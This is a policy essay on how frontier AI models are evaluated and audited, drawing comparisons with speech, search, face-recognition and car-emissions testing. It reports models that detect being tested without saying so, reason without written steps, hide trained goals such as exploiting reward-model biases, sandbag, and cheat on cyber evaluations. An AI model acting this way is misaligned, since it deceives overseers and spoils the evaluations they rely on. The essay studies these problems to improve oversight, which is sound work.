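One answer is to build more realistic tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated the work of a research assistant inside an AI company for *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, and none of the four models tested could reliably distinguish the simulation from real use. This is the best evidence that behavioural testing can be improved without access to a model's internals. But all four models dated from 2025, and evaluators will have to keep making their simulations more convincing as models get better at spotting them. In UK AISI's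 later tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that awareness of being tested had changed how they behaved.

Evaluators usually look for signs that a model is aware of being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. But in AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time and disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous limit among models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that several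 of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated.

Training decisions are part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some changes to a model's architecture improve its ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, can make the model better at controlling what it writes. An auditor who sees only the finished model's outputs cannot tell which of these choices the developer made.

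At least one outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026). The evaluator was right to decline. But if the law had required an assessment before release, the developer could have looked for a less careful evaluator, as some vendors of security products reportedly did under the Common Criteria.

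### Looking inside a model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it can predict the next word. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in the activations that correspond to particular ideas. Their simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that they train on labelled examples, such as activations from honest and dishonest answers. A sparse autoencoder does not need labels. It is a second neural network that learns to rebuild each list of activations, x, from a large dictionary of patterns, d₁, d₂ and so on:

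x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

The numbers f₁, f₂ and so on measure how strongly each pattern is present. Most are zero at any moment, and researchers can interpret the others by looking at the texts that activate them. The remainder, e, is what the dictionary does not capture. Researchers can also subtract a pattern while the model is running, a technique called steering. If the model's behaviour changes, the pattern probably helped to cause the original behaviour.

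*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a goal that a model was hiding. One team trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and to conceal its goal. The model also exploited biases that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high grades from reward models.

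Four other teams, who did not know the goal, had three days to investigate the model. The three teams that could examine its weights (the numbers that define it) and its training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

The exercise is good evidence for deep access, but weaker evidence for interpretability. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data, so it is unclear how well interpretability would have worked alone. Four teams is also a very small sample. For a regulator, the more useful finding may be that access to the training data helped, because searching documents is a much more mature technique than interpreting activations.

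Later that year Anthropic applied interpretability to a model it was about to release, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the system card, the safety document published with the model, researchers compared the model's internal patterns at different stages of training and found that those associated with fake or suspicious situations had become much stronger. When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind and reran the behavioural tests, the model misbehaved more often in some of them. Anthropic still judged it better aligned than its predecessors, but now knew that the model's awareness of being tested accounted for part of its good score.

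Hua and colleagues (2025) tested steering on a model whose true behaviour they knew, because they had trained it to act differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted the model's activations, it behaved during a test as it did with real users, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Steering is so far the most direct answer to evaluation awareness, and it requires access to the model's internals.

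Anthropic made wider use of these methods in 2026. In about 29% of its main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers found internal signs of test awareness that the model's written reasoning did not mention. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript of an automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scored from 1 to 10 how much test awareness had shaped the model's behaviour. A score of 6 or higher meant that the internal evidence connected the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

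### Doubts about interpretability audits

The 43% figure shows that interpretability can reveal a lot, but a regulator could do little with it at present. As cheema complains, Anthropic's system card barely estimates whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate nobody can work out the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already acknowledged a related problem in August, listing among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

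A probe may also learn to recognise formatting instead of what it was meant to detect, if all the test examples in its training set are formatted one way and all the real conversations another. Devbunova (2026) raises this concern about probes for evaluation awareness and recommends combining several kinds of measurement.

Some tools have failed on examples unlike those they were developed on. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* reports that their detectors built on sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple probe on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team decided to give this research lower priority. Anthropic has continued to use sparse autoencoders, and both choices may be reasonable. But a treaty negotiated in 2024 that required audits with sparse autoencoders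 would have committed every signatory to a tool that leading researchers disagreed about a year later.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison of auditing tools, used 56 models, each built to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts and read the answers. Several tools that had worked well alone did not help the agent, perhaps because it did not know how to use the results. Hidden behaviours were easier to detect in models that had learned them from invented documents than in models that had learned them from examples. Anthropic's 2025 exercise also relied on invented documents, so its success rate may be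 higher than auditors could expect with a flaw that arose by accident.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current tools capture only part of a model's computation. Signs of deception may lie in what they leave out, such as the remainder e in the equation above, so failing to find a deceptive pattern is weak evidence that none exists. Nanda is equally sceptical that behavioural tests can give high confidence, and recommends using both methods as separate layers of defence.

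Suppose that 5% of new models have a serious hidden flaw, and that an audit finds such flaws 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Among models with a clean audit, the share that are flawed is

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%

The audit has reduced the risk to about a fifth of its earlier level, a worthwhile reduction, but one in a hundred models that pass is still dangerous. If the 80% detection rate comes from flaws that researchers planted, and the audit finds only 30% of natural ones, the remaining risk is about 3.6%. Nobody knows the detection rate for natural flaws, because a flaw that every method misses is never recorded.

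Interpretability audits cannot yet certify that a model is safe. But they have already corrected misleading results from behavioural tests, and a rule that left them short of staff would slow the research needed to make them more reliable.

### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, considers a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. For example, teachers who earn a bonus for test scores may spend less time on curiosity or clear speech, which the test does not cover.

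Imagine an AI company whose safety team has 100 weeks of expert time before a release. It spends b weeks on behavioural tests and i weeks on internal audits. The company values what it learns at

10√b + 10√i

The square roots mean that the first weeks of each kind of work reveal more than later ones. With no rule in force, the company does best by spending 50 weeks on each. Then a law makes behavioural tests compulsory, and the threat of fines doubles the value of doing them well. The company now maximises 20√b + 10√i. At the best split, one more week is worth the same in either use:

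20 / (2√b) = 10 / (2√i), so b = 4i

Behavioural tests get 80 weeks and interpretability audits get 20, which is 60% less than the audits had before. This happened even though nobody at the company has decided that the audits are useless and no law has discouraged them.

| Situation | Weeks on behavioural tests | Weeks on internal audits | Safety value (10√b + 10√i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, 100 weeks | 50 | 50 | 141 |
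| Rule, 100 weeks | 80 | 20 | 134 |
| Rule, 111 weeks | 89 | 22 | 141 |
| Rule, extra time available at a constant price | 200 | 50 | 212 |

The loss in safety is only about 5%, and an 11% larger budget makes up for it. The loss would be greater if internal audits found the more dangerous flaws. If society valued audit findings twice as highly as those of behavioural tests, the same shift would reduce the safety value by about 16%.

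The last row of the table shows that the crowding out of internal audits depends on experts being scarce. If the company can hire as many as it likes at the same price, the rule adds 150 weeks of behavioural testing and takes nothing from internal audits. For the largest developers, the main constraint is probably skilled people rather than money. Someone who can investigate a model's activations can usually also write behavioural tests, and training another such person takes years.

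The effect also disappears if the rule sets a minimum that the company already exceeds. In the example, a requirement of 40 weeks would change nothing, provided the company gained nothing by doing more.

The two kinds of work may also support each other. Anthropic's interpretability analysis of Mythos 5.2 started from transcripts that a behavioural audit had produced, so more behavioural testing gave the interpretability researchers more material. With exactly 100 weeks to divide, an extra week of behavioural testing still means one less week of interpretability work. But each remaining week of interpretability work would reveal more, which would give the company a reason to enlarge the team.

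Holmström and Milgrom proposed weakening the reward for the measured task or assigning the other tasks to different people. A regulator could apply the second approach by making one group responsible for the required tests and funding another to investigate whatever it finds suspicious.

### Deeper access in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, some developers voluntarily began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' reports, although it can require narrow redactions.

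METR's position had been much weaker shortly before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement. They could base it only on the internal version of the August risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers had to rely on Anthropic not to use its veto.

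In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so at least one of the four is well placed to examine a model's internals.

These arrangements are the opposite of what crowding out predicts, and they came soon after the EU began enforcing its testing duties in August. But the EU's Code of Practice asks for state-of-the-art evaluations rather than a fixed behavioural test, so it creates less of the incentive described in the multitask model. The arrangements also had another likely cause. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that AI agents attacked business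 and government websites during hacking tests earlier in the year, and that the heads of leading companies then committed to independent evaluation.

Evaluators can have deeper access without examining the model's internals. An embedded evaluator, for example, may spend most of the time on documents, interviews and records of past incidents. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outsiders need "white-box" access, which includes the model's internal workings, to counter evaluation awareness. Without it, governments may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo's business is conducting evaluations, so it would gain from such a requirement, but the results with Sonnet 4.5 support its technical argument.

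Companies can also end voluntary access whenever they choose. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has heard evaluators say that they must be careful because they want companies to "let us back in". More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. California's governor appointed experts to recommend by November whether to require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers, and whether to define an adequate AI audit. A right of access would protect evaluators who publish bad news, but a detailed definition of an adequate audit would be riskier because it could turn an open investigation into another fixed test.

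### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access available to ordinary customers. They proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Access to the model and company | What the audit can miss | Rough cost | Expected to be feasible |
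|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Prompts to several versions, written reasoning, safety filters switched on or off, a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to elicit, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Some model internals, samples of training data and logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
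| AAL-3 | Full internals of all models, training data, continuous monitoring, any decision or employee | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

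Suppose a developer has secretly trained a second model without safeguards. At AAL-1, auditors spend only a few weeks on the audit and would not look for it. At AAL-2, they spend months at the company and could notice a discrepancy in the records of computing power, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they can account for all the computing power and should find any major training run. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the company may have tampered with the records, such as under a treaty between the United States and China.

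Interpretability work begins at AAL-2, where auditors use access to a model's internals to investigate sandbagging and other behaviour that is hard to detect. AAL-3 calls for "comprehensive interpretability research" on the company's models. The technical work at AAL-1 is mostly behavioural, so a country that required only AAL-1 would create roughly the incentive in the worked example. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry.

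One important improvement over the Common Criteria is that each level comes with a plain statement of what it cannot detect. The proposal would also have auditors state when their findings lapse. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports and found that none stated when its findings would become obsolete, and only 7 specified what access and resources the evaluators had. Only 2 of the 21 laws, guidelines and company policies it reviewed called for information on access and resources. If a rule does not require auditors to disclose how much access they had, a company can satisfy it with the shallowest audit available.

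The proposal presents its dates and costs as guesses, and the feasibility of the upper levels depends on large investments. Many contributors work for organisations that carry out evaluations and would have more work if governments adopted the scheme. A government that required AAL-3 today would require research that nobody yet knows how to complete. Companies and auditors would have to agree on a procedure that counts as comprehensive, and would probably choose one that was available and repeatable. That procedure would then remain compulsory for interpretability audits after it became outdated.

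### Measuring crowding out

Nobody seems to have measured crowding out in AI safety. The multitask model shows that it could happen, but the numbers in the example are invented. Companies do not publish how many hours they spend on each kind of evaluation, and binding requirements to test frontier models are too recent to have produced a time series.

Few binding rules existed in 2025, so the scarcity of deep audits that year is not evidence that compliance rules crowd them out. Companies had other reasons to restrict access, such as protecting trade secrets, and the methods were immature. The wider access in late 2026 is weak evidence against crowding out. Testing the claim properly would require a rule that attached penalties to particular behavioural tests, which might happen if a future European standard named specific benchmarks.

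Researchers would have trouble finding a comparison group to test whether a standard crowds out interpretability work, since nearly all leading developers sell in Europe. They could compare companies just above the EU's computing threshold with companies just below it, where the duty to evaluate systemic risks does not normally apply. If interpretability work grew more slowly above the threshold after the standard took effect, that would be a sign of crowding out. The comparison would be rough, because the larger companies differ in other ways and can hire from the smaller ones.

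The EU's AI Office could start collecting the necessary data now. Developers already describe their evaluations in the reports they send the Office before releasing a model, and it could ask them to add the staff time spent on behavioural tests, internal audits and reviews of training. The Office would then have several years of figures from before any standard specified a particular test.

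## Government benchmarks in speech, search and face recognition, and the case for early AI standards

Common tests have a better record in computer science than in the regulation of drugs, security products and chemicals, where regulators often kept a test long after people had found its faults. Since the 1980s, US government agencies have organised common tests of software that transcribes speech, searches documents and recognises faces. All three technologies worked poorly when the tests began and then improved enormously. These early tests did a lot of good, which is a reason to doubt that governments should wait before agreeing on common AI tests.

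### Speech recognition

In the early 1980s each speech laboratory tested its software on its own recordings, so outsiders could hardly tell which systems worked. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted protection against inflated claims, so from 1987 it organised most of its speech research around common tests. Liberman, in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, calls this a "common task". Researchers get the same training data, compete openly and are ranked by a formula.

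The formula was the word error rate. Scoring software lines up the computer's transcript with a correct one of N words and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted ones (D) and the inserted ones (I):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If a doctor dictates "do not give the patient penicillin", the word error rate is 1/6, or 17%, whether the software drops "not" or writes "a patient" instead of "the patient".

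The organisers made the tasks harder as the systems improved, moving from sentences about naval matters, read aloud from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, to newspaper articles, broadcast news and telephone conversations. NIST's *Benchmark Tests* lists the broadcast news series as running only from 1996 to 1999. The lowest error rate in the 1998 round was 13.5%, down from 16.2% the year before, although the recordings were different (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*). A new series began in April 2002, according to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*. The organisers also varied the set-up. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* describes a round in June 1988 that, unlike DARPA's other tests, used the same recordings for systems trained on the speaker's voice and systems that were not.

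Faster computers would have improved speech recognition even without the yearly tests. The tests may also have delayed the adoption of neural networks. In 1996 the speech researchers Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan argued that a new approach usually makes more errors at first, so a laboratory judged on its error rate has a reason to keep refining the old one. Bourlard and Morgan were working on neural networks, then a minority interest. About 15 years later neural networks overtook the established methods, and a fall of about a third in errors on a NIST telephone test helped convince people that they were better.

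An average error rate also hides differences between groups. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial speech recognition systems from five large companies and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

### The TREC search evaluations

In 1992 NIST and DARPA started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) to find out whether search methods developed on small collections would work on large ones. They gave 25 research groups about two gigabytes of newspaper articles, government notices and other documents, a huge amount at the time. Each group ran the same set of queries and returned a ranked list of documents for each query.

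Nobody could read every document to decide which ones answered a query. NIST therefore pooled the documents that the participants had ranked highest, and its assessors judged only those. It then scored each list by average precision. Suppose that three documents in the collection are relevant, and a system ranks them first, third and sixth. At each of those positions, the scorer works out what share of the list so far is relevant, and averages the results:

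(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 ≈ 0.72

A system that put all three at the top would score 1.

Retrieval effectiveness roughly doubled in TREC's first six years. This estimate is more reliable than most because Cornell University's team ran successive versions of its search system on the same collections. Otherwise, scores might have risen only because one year's queries were easier.

In a 2010 study for NIST, the research institute RTI International estimated that every dollar NIST and its partners had invested in TREC produced $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits for search researchers, who did not have to build their own test collections. RTI also attributed about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009 to TREC. The first estimate relied heavily on researchers' own valuations of a service they liked, and the second required a judgement about what search companies would have done without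 TREC. But even if the benefits to researchers were half the lower estimate, they would still have exceeded the programme's cost.

TREC added and dropped tasks, which it calls tracks, nearly every year. It ended its original search task after 1999, when progress had levelled off, and started tracks on answering questions, filtering spam and finding evidence for lawsuits. The standard measure did not account for the behaviour and needs of searchers, who may rephrase a query, give up after one page or need only one good document. Pooling also put unfamiliar methods at a disadvantage when researchers later reused a collection, because a relevant document that no earlier participant had found counted as a mistake.

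The old collections had been a good test, but with no organiser to run a new round, researchers kept using them out of habit after the original task ended. In 2009 Timothy Armstrong and colleagues reviewed a decade of published results on the collections and found no overall upward trend. Many papers reported an improvement, but only over a weak system chosen for comparison.

### Face recognition

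The US government began testing face recognition in 1993, and NIST has run a continuous programme since 2017. Developers can submit software throughout the year instead of waiting for a competition. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs that developers never see, and publishes the results.

Software that compares a traveller's face with a passport photo can accept an impostor (a false match) or reject the right person (a false non-match). Developers can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, so NIST fixes the rate of false matches and measures false non-matches. With one false match allowed per 1,000 comparisons, the best systems rejected the right person 79% of the time in 1993, 20% in 2002 and 1% in 2006. Better photographs explain some of the gain. In a separate test using police photographs of 12 million people, the share of searches that failed to find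 the right person fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018.

The headline figures gave little information about which people the software got wrong. In December 2019 NIST published a study of 189 algorithms, many of which produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The best algorithms showed much smaller differences. NIST had noticed differences between groups in earlier tests, but it began reporting them regularly only with this study. Because the programme ran continuously, NIST could easily make such additions. When people began wearing masks in 2020, it drew digital masks on its existing photographs and had results by July. The best algorithms failed to recognise about 5% of masked people, compared with about 0.3% of people normally.

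### Why these tests kept changing

The people who organised the tests were researchers, or worked closely with them, and wanted to learn something from each round. Once most systems did well on a task, it became boring, and the organisers had a professional reason to replace it. No certificates depended on keeping the old task. Participants joined because the results were useful to them. Weinstein (1994) describes a DARPA-backed workshop on language technology with 230 attendees, including 30 from nine countries outside the United States. Many of these 30 had voluntarily taken part in the formal tests.

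People were more open about mistakes because a low score was embarrassing but had no legal consequences. NIST (2000) published results from a telephone speech test on 5 April and found the next day that a bug had affected those of BBN, a participating company. NIST labelled the faulty run as a bug and left it in the record. By 11 April BBN and AT&T had both submitted corrected runs, which NIST added. If a failed run had kept a product off the market for a year, NIST would have needed an appeals procedure and BBN would have needed legal advice. TREC went further and barred participants from advertising their results, whereas security vendors could advertise their assurance level.

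In 2022 Virginia passed a law that made such a test a condition of police use of face recognition. Police could use an algorithm only if NIST had evaluated it in its Face Recognition Vendor Test and it had reached at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant sets of photographs, with little variation between demographic groups. NIST could still add new photographs and tasks to the test. But the law set no limit on false matches, although a looser threshold for declaring a match can raise the share of true positives. A vendor with results on several relevant sets could also rely on the best one. A year later NIST split the programme in two and retired the name used in the law.

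Researchers can therefore stay in charge of a test after it becomes a legal requirement, if the law leaves them alone, but changing the tasks is harder. Suppose a regulator in 1998 had required a word error rate below 15% on broadcast news. The best system, at 13.5%, would have passed. The best system limited to a processing time of ten times the recording's length, which was closer to something a customer could use, would have failed at 16.1%. If NIST had then moved to harder recordings, even the best system might have been barred from sale. Its maker would have lobbied to keep the old recordings, and a fair-minded official might well have agreed.

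The US tests carried no penalties, and compliance rules cannot preserve that. A regulator can soften the change by requiring companies to take part and publish their results without setting a pass mark, which would keep most of what made the tests useful. But this would not keep a dangerous model off the market unless the regulator also had the power to act on the results.

### The case for early AI standards

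*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site in 2026, argues that standardised evaluations would reduce costs for companies that operate in several regions and help new firms enter the market. Countries could then use the same tests under different rules, some voluntary and some mandatory. The roadmap recommends that developers of evaluations allow for different languages and uses, test systems throughout their life cycle, train qualified examiners, and distinguish between companies that build models and those that adapt them. It also recommends drawing on existing work, including a NIST project to speed up the drafting of standards.

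Comparability is the most convincing of these benefits. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns that if every government develops its own standards, companies could face overlapping sets of tests. Buyers and researchers would also struggle to compare results from different tests, as speech researchers did before 1987. But people can use the same test without a law requiring it. Speech researchers did so for decades, and the roadmap's argument about cost does not depend on a legal requirement either.

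A minimum standard for weak developers has to be compulsory, because a company that does little testing will not volunteer for a benchmark that shows this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that 20 companies had agreed, in May 2024 or later, to publish a safety policy for their most capable models. By December 2025, 12 companies had one. A minimum standard could reach the companies that lag behind, and it could be modest, such as testing a model for known dangerous abilities and letting somebody outside the company check the result. It would do harm if careful companies reduced their own testing to match it.

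Required tests would also create steady demand for evaluators, and some of the money they earn might pay for better methods. The US programmes are only limited evidence for this, because the government funded their research directly. Under the Common Criteria, vendors paid for the required tests but had little reason to pay for developing harder ones. Regulators could fund evaluation science more reliably by charging developers a fee and spending part of it on research.

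Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, along with government safety standards and investment in the science and secure facilities needed to interpret the results. Microsoft can afford to comply more easily than a small competitor, but it would also have to submit its own most advanced models for testing.

### Practice first, standards later

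In October 2024, Britain's AISI judged the science "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify that a model is safe. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* still describes good uses for them, such as checking companies' claims and helping developers fix their safeguards.

AISI's procedure shows why a certificate would have been premature. AISI was piloting three tiers of tests. Automated tests took a few days and covered many subjects, but were not very accurate. If they produced a worrying result, testers spent one or two weeks drawing out the model's abilities by hand. The deepest tier used expert red-teamers and sometimes human volunteers, and could take several weeks. AISI did not know how often the quick tests missed something that the slower ones would have caught. A rule that required only the first tier would have been practical, but nobody would have known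 how reliable a pass was.

Two years later the methods were still changing quickly. In the summer of 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changed the agent's measured ability. A detailed standard finalised that spring might have lacked both a check for cheating and a suitable limit on computing power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that most existing risk management standards for AI were written for narrow systems.

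On 12 October 2026, AISI set out a plan to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements. Developing best practice before formal standards resembles what happened in speech and search, where researchers tried a method for several rounds before anyone else relied on it. In the United States, NIST is taking a similar approach to human uplift studies, which the International Network's July guidance left out. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft for public comment on 24 November.

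AISI has another reason to avoid talk of mandates. It cannot legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in the country's rules.

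To close that gap without choosing a test, Parliament could require developers to give AISI access before release and let AISI decide how to use that access. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that AISI become an independent technical body that advances the science of evaluation, rather than a regulator. That would separate the people who design the tests from the people who punish a failure, much as NIST measures face recognition software and others decide whether to buy it. Somebody with legal powers would still need to act on AISI's findings.

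### Declaring the assumptions behind a test

A regulator could instead require developers to explain why their tests should be trusted. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers list the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify each one and submit them to outside experts.

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed a set of hacking tasks and concludes that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. This conclusion depends on at least three assumptions: that the evaluators thought of all the relevant ways to attack, that a model that fails these tasks could not succeed at a real attack by another route, and that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability.

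The last assumption has failed badly before. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Barnett and Thiergart, describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish the minimum a model can do but not the maximum.

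Claims about future models need even more support. Developers often plan to watch for a warning ability that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this plan, including that the warning ability is a prerequisite for the dangerous one and that it appears early enough for somebody to notice. They doubt that anyone can currently justify either assumption.

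The proposal improves on a fixed test because the developer has to defend the test again for every model. A saturated benchmark would be hard to defend, whatever its legal status. But Barnett and Thiergart also want development of high-risk systems to stop if the reasons are inadequate, and they believe nobody yet knows how to justify some of the assumptions about autonomous systems. If applied strictly, their rule would probably halt work on the most capable models. People who favour a pause will consider this the right result. A government that wants development to continue would be tempted to accept weak reasons, and developers could end up filling in the declaration with standard answers.

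A milder version that doesn't halt all development would still be useful. A regulator could publish which assumptions the reviewers rejected and require extra safeguards for the risks those assumptions concern. Barnett and Thiergart think developers should run evaluations even when the assumptions are doubtful, as long as they don't present the results as proof of safety.

### Tests without consequences

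Some campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction object to safety evaluations altogether. They argue that evaluations are worthless unless a law stops companies from releasing dangerous models, and say they know of no release that outside evaluators have blocked. They also argue that evaluations reverse the burden of proof, because a company may continue until somebody shows that its model is dangerous, when it should first have to prove that the model is safe. They doubt the independence of evaluators who rely on developers for access and often belong to the same social circle.

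Defenders of evaluations reply that rules are easier to pass when working tests and trained staff already exist. They cite the US drug system, which only began requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked in 1962. Earlier laws had laid the groundwork, and public outcry over a disaster then created the political will. They add that regulators in other technical fields also recruit from industry, because few other people understand the subject. Some accept that funders should support evaluators with no ties to the developers.

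The reply about groundwork is sound, but only if the law is eventually passed. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that each alarming result with no effect on a release teaches people to ignore the next one. If the model then causes no harm, opponents of regulation can accuse the evaluators of raising a false alarm. Leicht was writing around the release of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, when no country made release depend on a test result. The EU's AI Office can now restrict or recall a model, so evaluations there can have consequences even without a fixed pass mark. Leicht suggests that evaluators, or somebody who combines their findings, should end with a clear recommendation about release, which would let people check later whether the warning was right.

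### What happens while governments wait

Without an agreed method for testing their models, developers choose their own. Many of the published safety policies that METR compared use capability thresholds, but each company writes its own policy and can revise it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the industry's emerging practices and presents them as a snapshot of a fast-moving science. Meanwhile, companies have hired staff, built software and trained outside contractors to carry out these practices.

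Researchers can keep using a test out of habit for as long as they would if the law required it. In 2016 Microsoft announced that its software had matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations, with a word error rate of 5.9% on one part of the test. The recordings came from NIST's March 2000 test, the one in which BBN found its bug. No one required researchers to use these recordings, but they did because everyone else had and because results on newer ones would have been harder to compare.

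A company can abandon such a habit whenever it likes, but not a treaty requirement. If an accident makes governments want a rule within months, they will probably turn to the tests the largest developers already use, since those tests exist and have people to run them. Microsoft's proposal similarly recommends that governments build on practices "already emerging across industry". Some of those practices may be excellent, but developers chose them while also deciding whether to release their own models, and outsiders have had little chance to compare them with alternatives.

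## Secret and changing tests for cars, banks and AI models

A government that has to take over an existing test can still keep the questions secret and change them often. Developers then cannot train their models on the questions, and officials can drop a stale question without reopening an agreement. European car regulators, by contrast, spent decades publishing every detail of their emissions test. The US Federal Reserve kept much of its test for banks secret, but in September 2026 it agreed to make a good part of that public.

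### The fixed test for European cars

Before a new model of car could go on sale in the European Union, a laboratory ran it on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, the New European Driving Cycle. Manufacturers knew the sequence second by second. Using the same sequence for every car made the results comparable. In 2009 the EU set binding limits on the average CO₂ emissions of new cars, with penalties based on the test results. Regulators had last amended the cycle in the 1990s.

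For the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared the official figures with fuel records for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. They measured

gap = (road emissions − official emissions) / official emissions

The gap between official and on-road CO₂ emissions grew from 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for cars from 2017. It had already reached 38% for 2014, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *ICCT*. Between 2001 and 2017, the average official figure fell by 30%, from 170 to 119 grams of CO₂ per kilometre, but estimated emissions on the road fell by only 10%.

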